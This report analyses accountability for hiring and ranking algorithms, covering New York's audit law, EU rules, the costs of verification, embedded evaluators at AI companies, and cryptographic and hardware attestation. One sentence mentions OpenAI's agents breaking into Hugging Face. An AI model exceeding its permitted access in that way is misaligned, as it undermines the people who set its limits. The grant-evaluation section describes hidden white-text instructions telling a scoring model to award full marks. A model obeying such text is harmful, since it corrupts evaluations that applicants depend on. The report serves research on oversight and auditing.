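Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group X and 45 of 100 from group Y, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their group. If all of them were from Y and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Y would be 45/120 and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08. Across the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below four fifths under the worst-case assumption about the missing people. If the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case assumption is extreme, but a reader of a single audit cannot rule it out.

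About one audit report in six relied on test data, and in at least one of them the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit revealed nothing about the tool. Several employers using HireVue's software posted partly identical results. They had probably pooled their data, which the rules allow, but job seekers could not tell how a particular employer used the software. Employers must state when they started using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86% of the audits. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by one for 2024, and some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, so the earlier one disappeared.

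### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain, but three quarters of their calls never reached the department, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. One caller was advised to complain to the employer.

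Even with a working helpline, a low number of complaints would be weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected applicant who sees no notice cannot easily tell whether a tool was used. Applicants are therefore badly placed to enforce the duty to inform them.

The department had also looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, carries out such audits. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The figure is a count of potential violations, so it does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The review shows that the city overlooked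 faults in documents that anyone could read. It did not measure how many employers should have published an audit and did not, because the department had picked the 32 from researchers' lists of companies that had published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and to consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had hardly used. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt say that it allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tries it.

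In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action against any employer under Local Law 144. The law was still in force in the autumn of 2026, and the department had become more assertive. Sam Levine, a former director of the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Consumer Protection, became the department's commissioner at the start of that year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

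### Other American rules

States that followed New York City have mostly required disclosure but not an audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of these states, including Connecticut, where employers will have to tell applicants a tool's trade name and purpose, what personal data it analyses and how, and where the data come from, starting in October 2027. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to make employers state the main reasons for rejecting someone. A court may consider an employer's own bias tests in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to run them.

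Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The state also prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended, and the use of postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. By June it had postponed the detailed rules on what a notice must contain. Unlike New York City's law, Illinois's law regulates the outcome of these decisions, but no one has to measure that outcome unless somebody sues.

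The usual standard for judging published impact ratios may also be withdrawn soon. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. New York City's formula for calculating the ratio would remain because it is in the city's own rules, but employers and applicants would lose that standard for judging the result.

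American rules for the largest AI developers started with disclosure and are now adding checks. Since January 2026, California has required these developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These audits concern a company's safety practices, so they would not show whether a hiring tool built on its model treats applicants fairly.

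### Ranking rules in the European Union

Since July 2020, the European Union has required some vendors to explain their rankings. Its Platform-to-Business Regulation protects companies that sell through online marketplaces, app stores and booking sites, or that depend on search engines. Under Article 5, these services must state the main parameters that determine a ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. They must also disclose whether a seller can pay for a better position. They do not have to reveal their algorithms, or anything that would make it easy to manipulate the results at consumers' expense.

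This is less than American regulators required in 1984, when owners of flight reservation systems had to supply the actual weights. The article requires enough detail for businesses to understand how the ranking works, but it does not specify whether a parameter's importance means its weight in the formula or its effect on the results. That leaves room for the misunderstanding that Stoyanovich and Goodman warned about. The regulation does not cover hiring, but if it did, the vendor of the hiring ranker could truthfully name the test first because it has the largest weight.

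Member states enforce the regulation, and trade associations can take a platform to court. In its first review, in September 2023, the European Commission concluded that the regulation had not yet reached its full potential, partly because many businesses and smaller platforms knew little about it. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation, arguing that newer laws covered many of the same matters. The repeal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

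The Digital Services Act, one of those newer laws, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 extends the duty to state the main parameters to recommender systems on all but small online platforms. Platforms must tell ordinary users, instead of sellers, which criteria matter most in deciding what they see, why those criteria matter most, and how they can change the settings.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also undergo an independent audit every year under Article 37. The auditor checks the company's compliance with the act, including Article 27, so the audit can reveal that a published description of a recommender is wrong. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has a month to set out how it will fix the problems or to justify not following the recommendations. It must then publish the audit report, though it may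 remove confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024. New York, by contrast, does not require any response from an employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.33.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outsiders do some of the checking. Large platforms must give qualified researchers access to publicly available data on their sites. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. Regulators can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Ibrahim and colleagues had no comparable right to data in the United States, where TikTok's bot detection ended their audit of its feed.

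In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access. The European regulator has an advantage over New York's because the Commission itself lists the companies the law applies to, so a platform can't quietly decide that it is exempt. LinkedIn is on the list, so the duties cover the jobs it recommends to users, but they don't cover the software employers use to rank applicants.

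### The right to an explanation

A rejected applicant in Europe may be able to demand an explanation under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

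A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that rating. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision took no action. The dispute then went to the Court of Justice.

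The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to Stoyanovich and Goodman's argument that a rule alone does not make an outcome interpretable. In the hiring ranker, the vendor could tell E that an experience mark above .55, instead of .50, would have won the last interview.

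Even this short answer lets E work out that D scored .750. The Court ruled that a company may not simply refuse to give an explanation because it believes this would expose a trade secret or someone else's protected data. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting it may see. National law cannot replace this case-by-case decision with a blanket exclusion of trade secrets from the right of access.

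As in New York, much depends on how heavily somebody relied on the software. The rule on automated decisions does not apply if a recruiter seriously reconsiders each applicant. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A vendor may therefore owe applicants an explanation directly if its customers routinely interview the top four. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a further right, under which the employer would have to explain the role that a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, played in a decision.

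D lost the interview because F's score was raised to .760 as a favour, but a correct explanation would not reveal that. The vendor could truthfully tell D that a score above .760 would have been enough. But if the vendor refused to explain, claiming that the other applicants' marks were confidential, it would have to show those marks to the authority or the court, and an official who recalculated F's score would discover the change.

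## Who bears the cost of disclosure and of verification

When a data protection official recalculates F's score, taxpayers pay for the check. Stoyanovich and Goodman wanted the vendor to bear more of the cost of finding out about a ranker because they saw it as the "least cost avoider". That term comes from a theory of accident law that supports their conclusion only under certain conditions.

### The cheapest cost avoider

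Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for the harm. Suppose an unguarded machine causes injuries that cost £1,000 a year. The maker could prevent them by fitting a guard for £50, or the owner could run the machine slowly and lose £200 of output. If the maker has to pay for injuries, it will fit the guard without being ordered to. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, saying that the loss should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison.

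With the hiring ranker, the harm might be that an employer unknowingly relies for years on shortlists that depend almost entirely on experience. Calabresi's theory supports placing the duty to publish on the vendor only if the vendor can produce the relevant facts more cheaply than anyone else, publishing them leads somebody to act differently, and the vendor loses something if they are wrong. The machine maker pays for injuries, so it has a reason to make sure the guard works. But a vendor with a duty to publish pays only for the label. If it leaves G and H out of the table to make its figures look better, the harm falls on the applicants and the employer. Calabresi's argument therefore supports liability for false labels at least as strongly as it supports a duty to publish labels.

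The comparison with food wrongly assumes that every shopper would have to repeat the manufacturer's analysis, when an outsider can check a product once and tell everyone else. Suppose the vendor needs 10 hours to prepare a label, an outsider needs 100 hours to check the ranker, and 500 recruiters each spend 15 minutes reading what either publishes.

| Who finds out | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
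| The vendor, who publishes a label | 10 + 500 × 0.25 | 135 |
| One outsider, who publishes the results | 100 + 500 × 0.25 | 225 |
| Every recruiter separately | 500 × 100 | 50,000 |

A label takes 135 hours, compared with 50,000 if people have to test for themselves, like the shoppers with chemistry labs that Yang and colleagues describe. In practice, the alternative to a label is more often a published investigation like ProPublica's, which brings the 50,000 hours down to 225.

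The larger problem with outside checks is that nobody has to carry them out. If a check takes 100 hours and its results would save 500 recruiters five hours each, it would save them 2,500 hours in total, but no single recruiter would spend 100 hours to save five. These checks therefore depend on journalists, academics and charities, who choose the systems that interest them.

### Four kinds of cost

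The word "burden" covers the work of producing information about a system, checking that it is true, understanding it and acting on it.

| Method | Producing | Checking | Understanding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Vendor, with data from the employer | Nobody, unless an outsider volunteers | Users and decision subjects | Users and decision subjects |
| Outside audit | Auditor and whoever funds it | Other researchers, and the vendor if it disputes the results | Auditor, then readers of the report | Users, decision subjects and regulators |
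| Commissioned audit | Vendor or employer | Auditor, at the client's expense | Client, and readers if the client publishes | Client, and others if they learn the results |
| Reverse engineering | Decision subjects or researchers | The same people, on new cases | The same people | Decision subjects and regulators |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Vendor | Anyone with the right software | Whoever chose the property, then readers | Users, decision subjects and regulators |

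A label mainly changes who does the work of producing information. In the invented figures, recruiters still spend 125 of the 135 hours reading. The work of acting on the information falls to much the same people under every method, unless a law shifts it. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for the largest platforms by requiring them to answer an auditor's criticisms within a month.

Correcting a problem can also become legally riskier with time. Kroll and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a promotion test for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and the city discarded the results, partly because it feared a discrimination suit. The Supreme Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before taking such a step, but it did not object to employers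 designing a test in advance to give everybody a fair opportunity. By the same reasoning, the vendor of the hiring ranker could safely reconsider the weight for experience before a vacancy opens. An employer who saw the impact ratio of 0.33 and then replaced D with E because of E's group would risk liability. An audit of the finished shortlist might therefore reveal a problem that the employer could have corrected more safely a month earlier.

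### What disclosure and checking have cost

Basic documentation takes little time. Liang and colleagues' detailed model cards took about 40 minutes each, although the person writing them had not built the models. Complying with a whole set of legal duties costs much more, because the duties go well beyond documentation. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500.

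The Commission also expected each user to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight of the system. On these figures, a single employer would spend as much as the supplier within about two years. If 100 employers bought the same system, they would together pay nearly all the cost, even though the supplier has most of the duties.

Some of the information that Stoyanovich and Goodman want would also be expensive for the vendor to produce. They ask whether the vendor evaluated the actual effect of the attributes it treats as important, and whether it tested the ranking's stability on realistic data. Somebody would have to track how well the people hired did their jobs to find out whether experience predicts good work. The employer knows this and the vendor usually does not, so the employer may be able to prevent this particular harm at lower cost.

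Outside investigations of AI companies have taken much more staff time than documentation has. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face spent 18 person-days on site. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks to study how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, excluding the time of the Anthropic employees who gave some fifteen interviews. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluator's plan to have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years.

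The sums involved are growing too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation.

Auditing a hiring tool under New York City's law should take far less time, since the auditor can calculate selection rates from a table that the client supplies. The calculation is much harder without that table. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, says an outside auditor needs data, adequate staff and powerful computers, among other things. A company can withhold the data however much money the auditor has. Researchers at New York University collected political advertisements from volunteers' Facebook feeds and found that Facebook's own public database of them was incomplete. Facebook then disabled the researchers' accounts,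 which effectively ended the study.

Published information can also take a lot of work to find, so a label saves readers effort only if they know where to look for it. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for New York's audit reports.

### Proofs, labels and the choice of what to ask

With zero-knowledge proofs, the vendor does almost all the work, including a calculation that may take hundreds of times as long as the scoring itself, while the applicant only runs a quick check. This is nearly the reverse of what Stoyanovich and Goodman described when they wrote that proofs, audits and reverse engineering all "put the burden of inquiry exclusively on individuals".

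The vendor also has to do much of this work before anyone has doubts. Kroll and colleagues say that the tools available during a system's design are far more powerful than those that can be added to a finished system. Suppose the hiring vendor filled a vacancy in March without publishing any commitments, and D asks for a proof in June. The vendor can prove that its current formula produces the scores it now reports, but not that it used the same formula and marks in March.

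Proofs therefore fit the least-cost argument fairly well, because only the vendor can prepare the evidence, and doing so in advance costs least. But they don't fit the 2018 contrast between verifying afterwards and disclosing in advance.

Whether a system comes with a label or a proof, someone has to decide which of its properties matter. A recruiter with a full label for the hiring ranker has to decide which of a dozen figures matters, and people do not always use such information well. If the recruiter instead has a proof that the impact ratio is at least 0.8, there is only one fact to understand, because a regulator has already chosen that property once for all readers.

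However, that body may be unable to complete this task. Kroll and colleagues warn engineers that they will not receive a complete specification of what the law requires. Legislators leave laws vague because they cannot agree on the details or foresee every case, or because nobody yet knows the best solution. Courts settle the meaning later in particular disputes. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise engineers to make systems reviewable, so that a court can also examine questions that nobody asked at the start. The hiring vendor's commitments would help with such a review. If a court decided in 2030 that employers must justify the weight they give to experience, it could order the vendor to open the formula from this year's vacancy.

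How serious the problem is depends on how well people understand the harm. Regulators already have the four-fifths rule for unequal selection rates, so they can ask for a proof or an audit of the ratio without much further research. The risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems is less well understood. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies do not make standardized claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants the evidence made public so that people can develop standards. Stoyanovich and Goodman's objection is strong in such a field, because outsiders who do not yet know what to ask gain most from information they did not ask for.

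### When the vendor pays the auditor

A vendor that pays for an audit can usually also choose the auditor, decide what to test and keep the results private. This is a drawback of making the vendor pay, even if doing so seems natural when the vendor should bear the burden. Consumer Reports argues that without common standards two auditors might reach very different conclusions about the same algorithm, so the choice of auditor can decide the result.

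Consumer Reports cites the audit of HireVue's video interview software as an example of narrow scope. After critics called the software biased and unscientific, HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which examined only one hiring test and not the company's whole process for evaluating candidates. HireVue announced the audit as a success. The vendor of the hiring ranker could likewise commission only a test with matched pairs of applicants and then advertise that the ranker had passed.

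When employers choose which audits to publish, the published results are distorted even if every audit is thorough. Suppose that the ranker's impact ratio is at least four fifths in 30% of vacancies. An employer who commissions separate audits of five vacancies and publishes the best one has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of publishing a ratio of at least four fifths. Some of New York's auditors described a simpler case, in which clients paid for an audit and then did not post it.

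The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the plants then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

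Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, even though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Consumer Reports would go further and have government agencies carry out audits or accredit the firms that do, though it expects the agencies to be short of money and staff.

### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

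In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Their later agreements show that a company can control a lot even when it does not pay the evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced such access for six METR staff, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR took no payment for its study of AI research at Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firms they assess.

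In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement of its terms.

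| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the work | About 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

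Anthropic has already used the right to remove information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it was, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body besides OpenAI's management will see everything.

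Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say when OpenAI refuses. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. A safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

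Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because it will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such an offer would make it harder for any auditor to stay independent.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges doubts that METR is independent even without a fee, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed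 Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and Gyges points out that Anthropic could take away any powers METR has at the company.

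## Labels backed by verification

In the United States, food manufacturers calculate and print the figures on nutrition labels, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later tests some products in a laboratory. A manufacturer cannot choose or dismiss the officials who check its labels. The nutrition label, which Stoyanovich and her co-authors took as their model, therefore combines disclosure with verification afterwards. Vendors of rankers could in principle combine the two as well.

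### How regulators check food labels

The FDA doesn't prescribe how a manufacturer arrives at its figures. The company may analyse the food or have software calculate the figures from the recipe, but it is responsible for getting them right. FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) explains how the agency checks them under section 101.9(g) of its regulations. Inspectors choose 12 shipping cases at random from one lot, such as a day's production, and take one package from each. The laboratory combines the 12 packages into a single sample, measures each nutrient and divides the result by the figure on the label. The permitted ratio depends on the nutrient:

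| Nutrient | Measured amount, compared with the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added vitamins, minerals, protein or fibre | At least 100% | Label says 6 mg of vitamin C: at least 6 mg |
| The same nutrients where they occur naturally | At least 80% | Label says 6 mg of vitamin C: at least 4.8 mg |
| Calories, sugars, fat, cholesterol, sodium | At most 120% | Label says 6 g of fat: at most 7.2 g |

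Reasonable errors in the other direction are usually acceptable, so a label may overstate the fat or understate the vitamins. Because the packages are combined, the test measures only their average. If 11 packages had the declared 6 g of fat per serving and the twelfth had 18 g, the combined sample would contain 7 g per serving, and the label would pass. CFIA, Canada's food inspection agency, also takes 12 packages but analyses them as three groups of four, which reveals some of the variation between packages.

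In 1994 and 1996 the FDA tested 300 randomly selected products. It found 87% and then 91% of the label figures within the permitted range, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Labels were more accurate on the figures most shoppers look for. In the first survey, 94% of fat figures and 93% of calorie figures were accurate, according to Deseret News' *Most food labels are accurate* (1994). In the second survey, only 54% of vitamin A figures were accurate, which the FDA (1996) attributed partly to the difficulty of standardizing how laboratories measure that vitamin.

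These percentages are shares of individual figures, not of whole labels. The 1996 survey made more than 2,000 measurements, or about seven per product. If each figure had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, about 48% of the labels would have contained at least one error. The true share was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same products, but it might not have been much lower than for some of the app privacy labels. Most of the food errors were small, however, whereas an app's label may omit a whole category of data.

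The FDA did little random checking afterwards. Between 2000 and 2006 it tested 1,651 products and found violations in 24%, but inspectors had often picked these products because something looked wrong, such as a candy bar labeled as having no fat or sugar. GAO found that by 2008 the agency had not repeated its random surveys and had no plans to. The office in charge had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff working on food labels.

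Shoppers can do without the chemistry lab that Yang and colleagues mention only because the manufacturer and the government have one. The food comparison is therefore a good argument against making every user run tests, but not against testing itself. Stoyanovich and Howe list seven properties that a label should have, but being checkable by somebody else is not among them.

Food labels are easy to check because the law defines the permitted error and anyone can buy the product and test it without the manufacturer's help. The hiring ranker's label is harder to check because the ranker runs on the vendor's computers and most figures on the label depend on applicants' private data. Cryptographers and hardware designers have developed two ways for outsiders to check such figures without seeing the model.

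### Model cards with proofs

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a vendor can attach zero-knowledge proofs to the figures on a model card. The vendor converts its model into the kind of arithmetic that the proofs require and runs it on a test dataset. For each test case, it proves that the output came from a model whose weights match a particular hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The vendor then publishes the accuracy or fairness figure with the proofs and the hash, but keeps the weights secret.

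The vendor can publish every output or only the total. If it publishes every output, readers can calculate figures that the vendor did not. They might discover that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy works much better on white men. This partly answers Stoyanovich and Goodman's objection that proofs help only people who know what to look for. However, competitors could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. Publishing only the total prevents this, but readers learn only what the vendor chose to prove.

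In South and colleagues' scheme, a user or auditor can challenge any later result to catch a vendor that uses a different model on real applicants. The vendor must then prove that the model with the published hash produced that result. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to these on-demand audits.

For a regression with about 30 parameters, South and colleagues took 0.1 seconds to prove each result and 0.01 seconds to check it. The hiring ranker is simpler, so proofs for all eight applicants should take less than a second. Proving one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes, though newer systems handle much larger models in seconds.

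Readers have to trust the cryptography, the software and the choice of test. South and colleagues admit that a proven figure is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine published schemes could, at least in some settings, certify figures that do not hold on fresh data. They recommend using test data that is independent of the model.

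Couteau and colleagues describe a way to get such data that resembles the FDA's random choice of shipping cases. The vendor first fixes its model. A public lottery draw then supplies a random number, which a public program uses to generate invented CVs as test cases. The vendor evaluates its model on all of them once, and any number of auditors can each check a small share. But the invented CVs may not resemble real ones, especially for small groups of applicants.

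People may also disagree about the right answer, much as laboratories had trouble agreeing on vitamin A. The method of Couteau and colleagues allows for this if the margin of error is more than twice the average disagreement. If the vendor's recruiters and the auditor's recruiters disagree about 3% of CVs, the auditor can confirm a figure only with a margin of error of more than six percentage points.

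### Tests in trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the computer's owner should not be able to read or change what is inside. It also computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key traceable to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to confirm which program ran, a procedure called remote attestation.

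Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model that the auditor may not see, with questions that the vendor may not see:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The sealed area starts up and shows by its signature that it is running the expected software.
3. The vendor sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
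4. The sealed area runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The statement goes into a public log.

Users can later get a signature with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model in the log. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for the vendor to prepare its model for them.

The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the sealed area, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Not using a graphics processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the sealed area roughly doubled it again. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original on the graphics processor, so a signed result for one version may not describe the other.

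Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combined a sealed area on an Intel processor with an Nvidia graphics processor that has similar protection. Testing a model with 8 billion parameters took 7.9 minutes with hashing and signing, and 7.7 minutes without them on the same hardware. For a single answer, these steps roughly tripled the time, mainly because the software had to hash the whole model. Over a conversation of 50 prompts, they accounted for about 11% of the total time.

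*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted hardware to produce a whole model card or datasheet. For each line, a short program in the hardware's sealed area calculates a figure, such as the model's accuracy, the difference between two groups' selection rates or the share of women in the training data. It signs the figure in a format that fits Hugging Face's model cards, so other software can read and check it. In the paper's tests, this added at most about 2% to the time needed to train a model, measure its accuracy or describe a dataset. Attesting one decision by the smallest model tested took about 30 milliseconds. This is many times longer than the decision itself, but the delay would hardly matter to an employer with eight applicants.

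*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a system for scoring research proposals, which is a closer match to hiring. For each proposal, the sealed area would sign a record of the original file, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model, the scoring rubric and the result. The agency could keep the rubric secret to prevent gaming, and an appeal board could still confirm that the agency had used the approved one. The software would also look for and report hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to award full marks. But the cleaning would happen outside the sealed area, so an auditor would have to repeat it to be sure that it had removed nothing else. The paper states that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

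Readers have to trust the company that made the trusted hardware. Researchers have broken into such sealed areas before, and a stolen signing key would let somebody forge results. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude from their guarantees both physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as how long a calculation takes. This is a serious gap if the vendor of a ranker owns the machine, because the vendor then has both physical access and a motive. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. However, a flaw in any one company's hardware could then expose the secret model or test.

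### A checked label for the hiring ranker

Suppose the vendor of the hiring ranker commits to its formula before the vacancy opens, and to the applicants' marks and groups before it calculates any scores. It then publishes a label with a zero-knowledge proof or a signature from trusted hardware for every calculated figure.

| Line on the label | What could confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
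| Weights: test 0.5, experience 0.3, interview 0.2 | Proof or attestation covering all eight scores | Whether the weights are sensible |
| Main ingredient: experience, with a rank correlation of .95 | Proof or attestation | Whether the marks are right |
| Stability: same shortlist for any experience weight from 0.28 to 0.50 | Proof or attestation | Whether this is the right range to consider |
| Selection rates: 3 of 4 from X, 1 of 4 from Y | Proof or attestation, plus a check that the applicants are real | Whether people stated their group correctly |
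| Data source: experience marks based on employment records | Former employers | Mistakes in the employers' own records |
| Data source: interview marks reflect how well people did | Nothing; a second interviewer can only offer another opinion | – |
| Purpose: selects people who will do the job well | Nothing at the time of hiring | – |

The stability line needs only two proofs, not one for every possible weight. If the test keeps its weight of 0.5, the gap between any two applicants' scores changes at a constant rate as weight moves from the interview to experience. An applicant who is ahead of another at both ends of the range is therefore ahead everywhere in between. The vendor only has to prove that A, B, C and D all beat the other four when experience has a weight of 0.28 and when it has 0.50. This method doesn't work for a language model, whose vendor could at best attest how the shortlist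 changed in a number of test runs.

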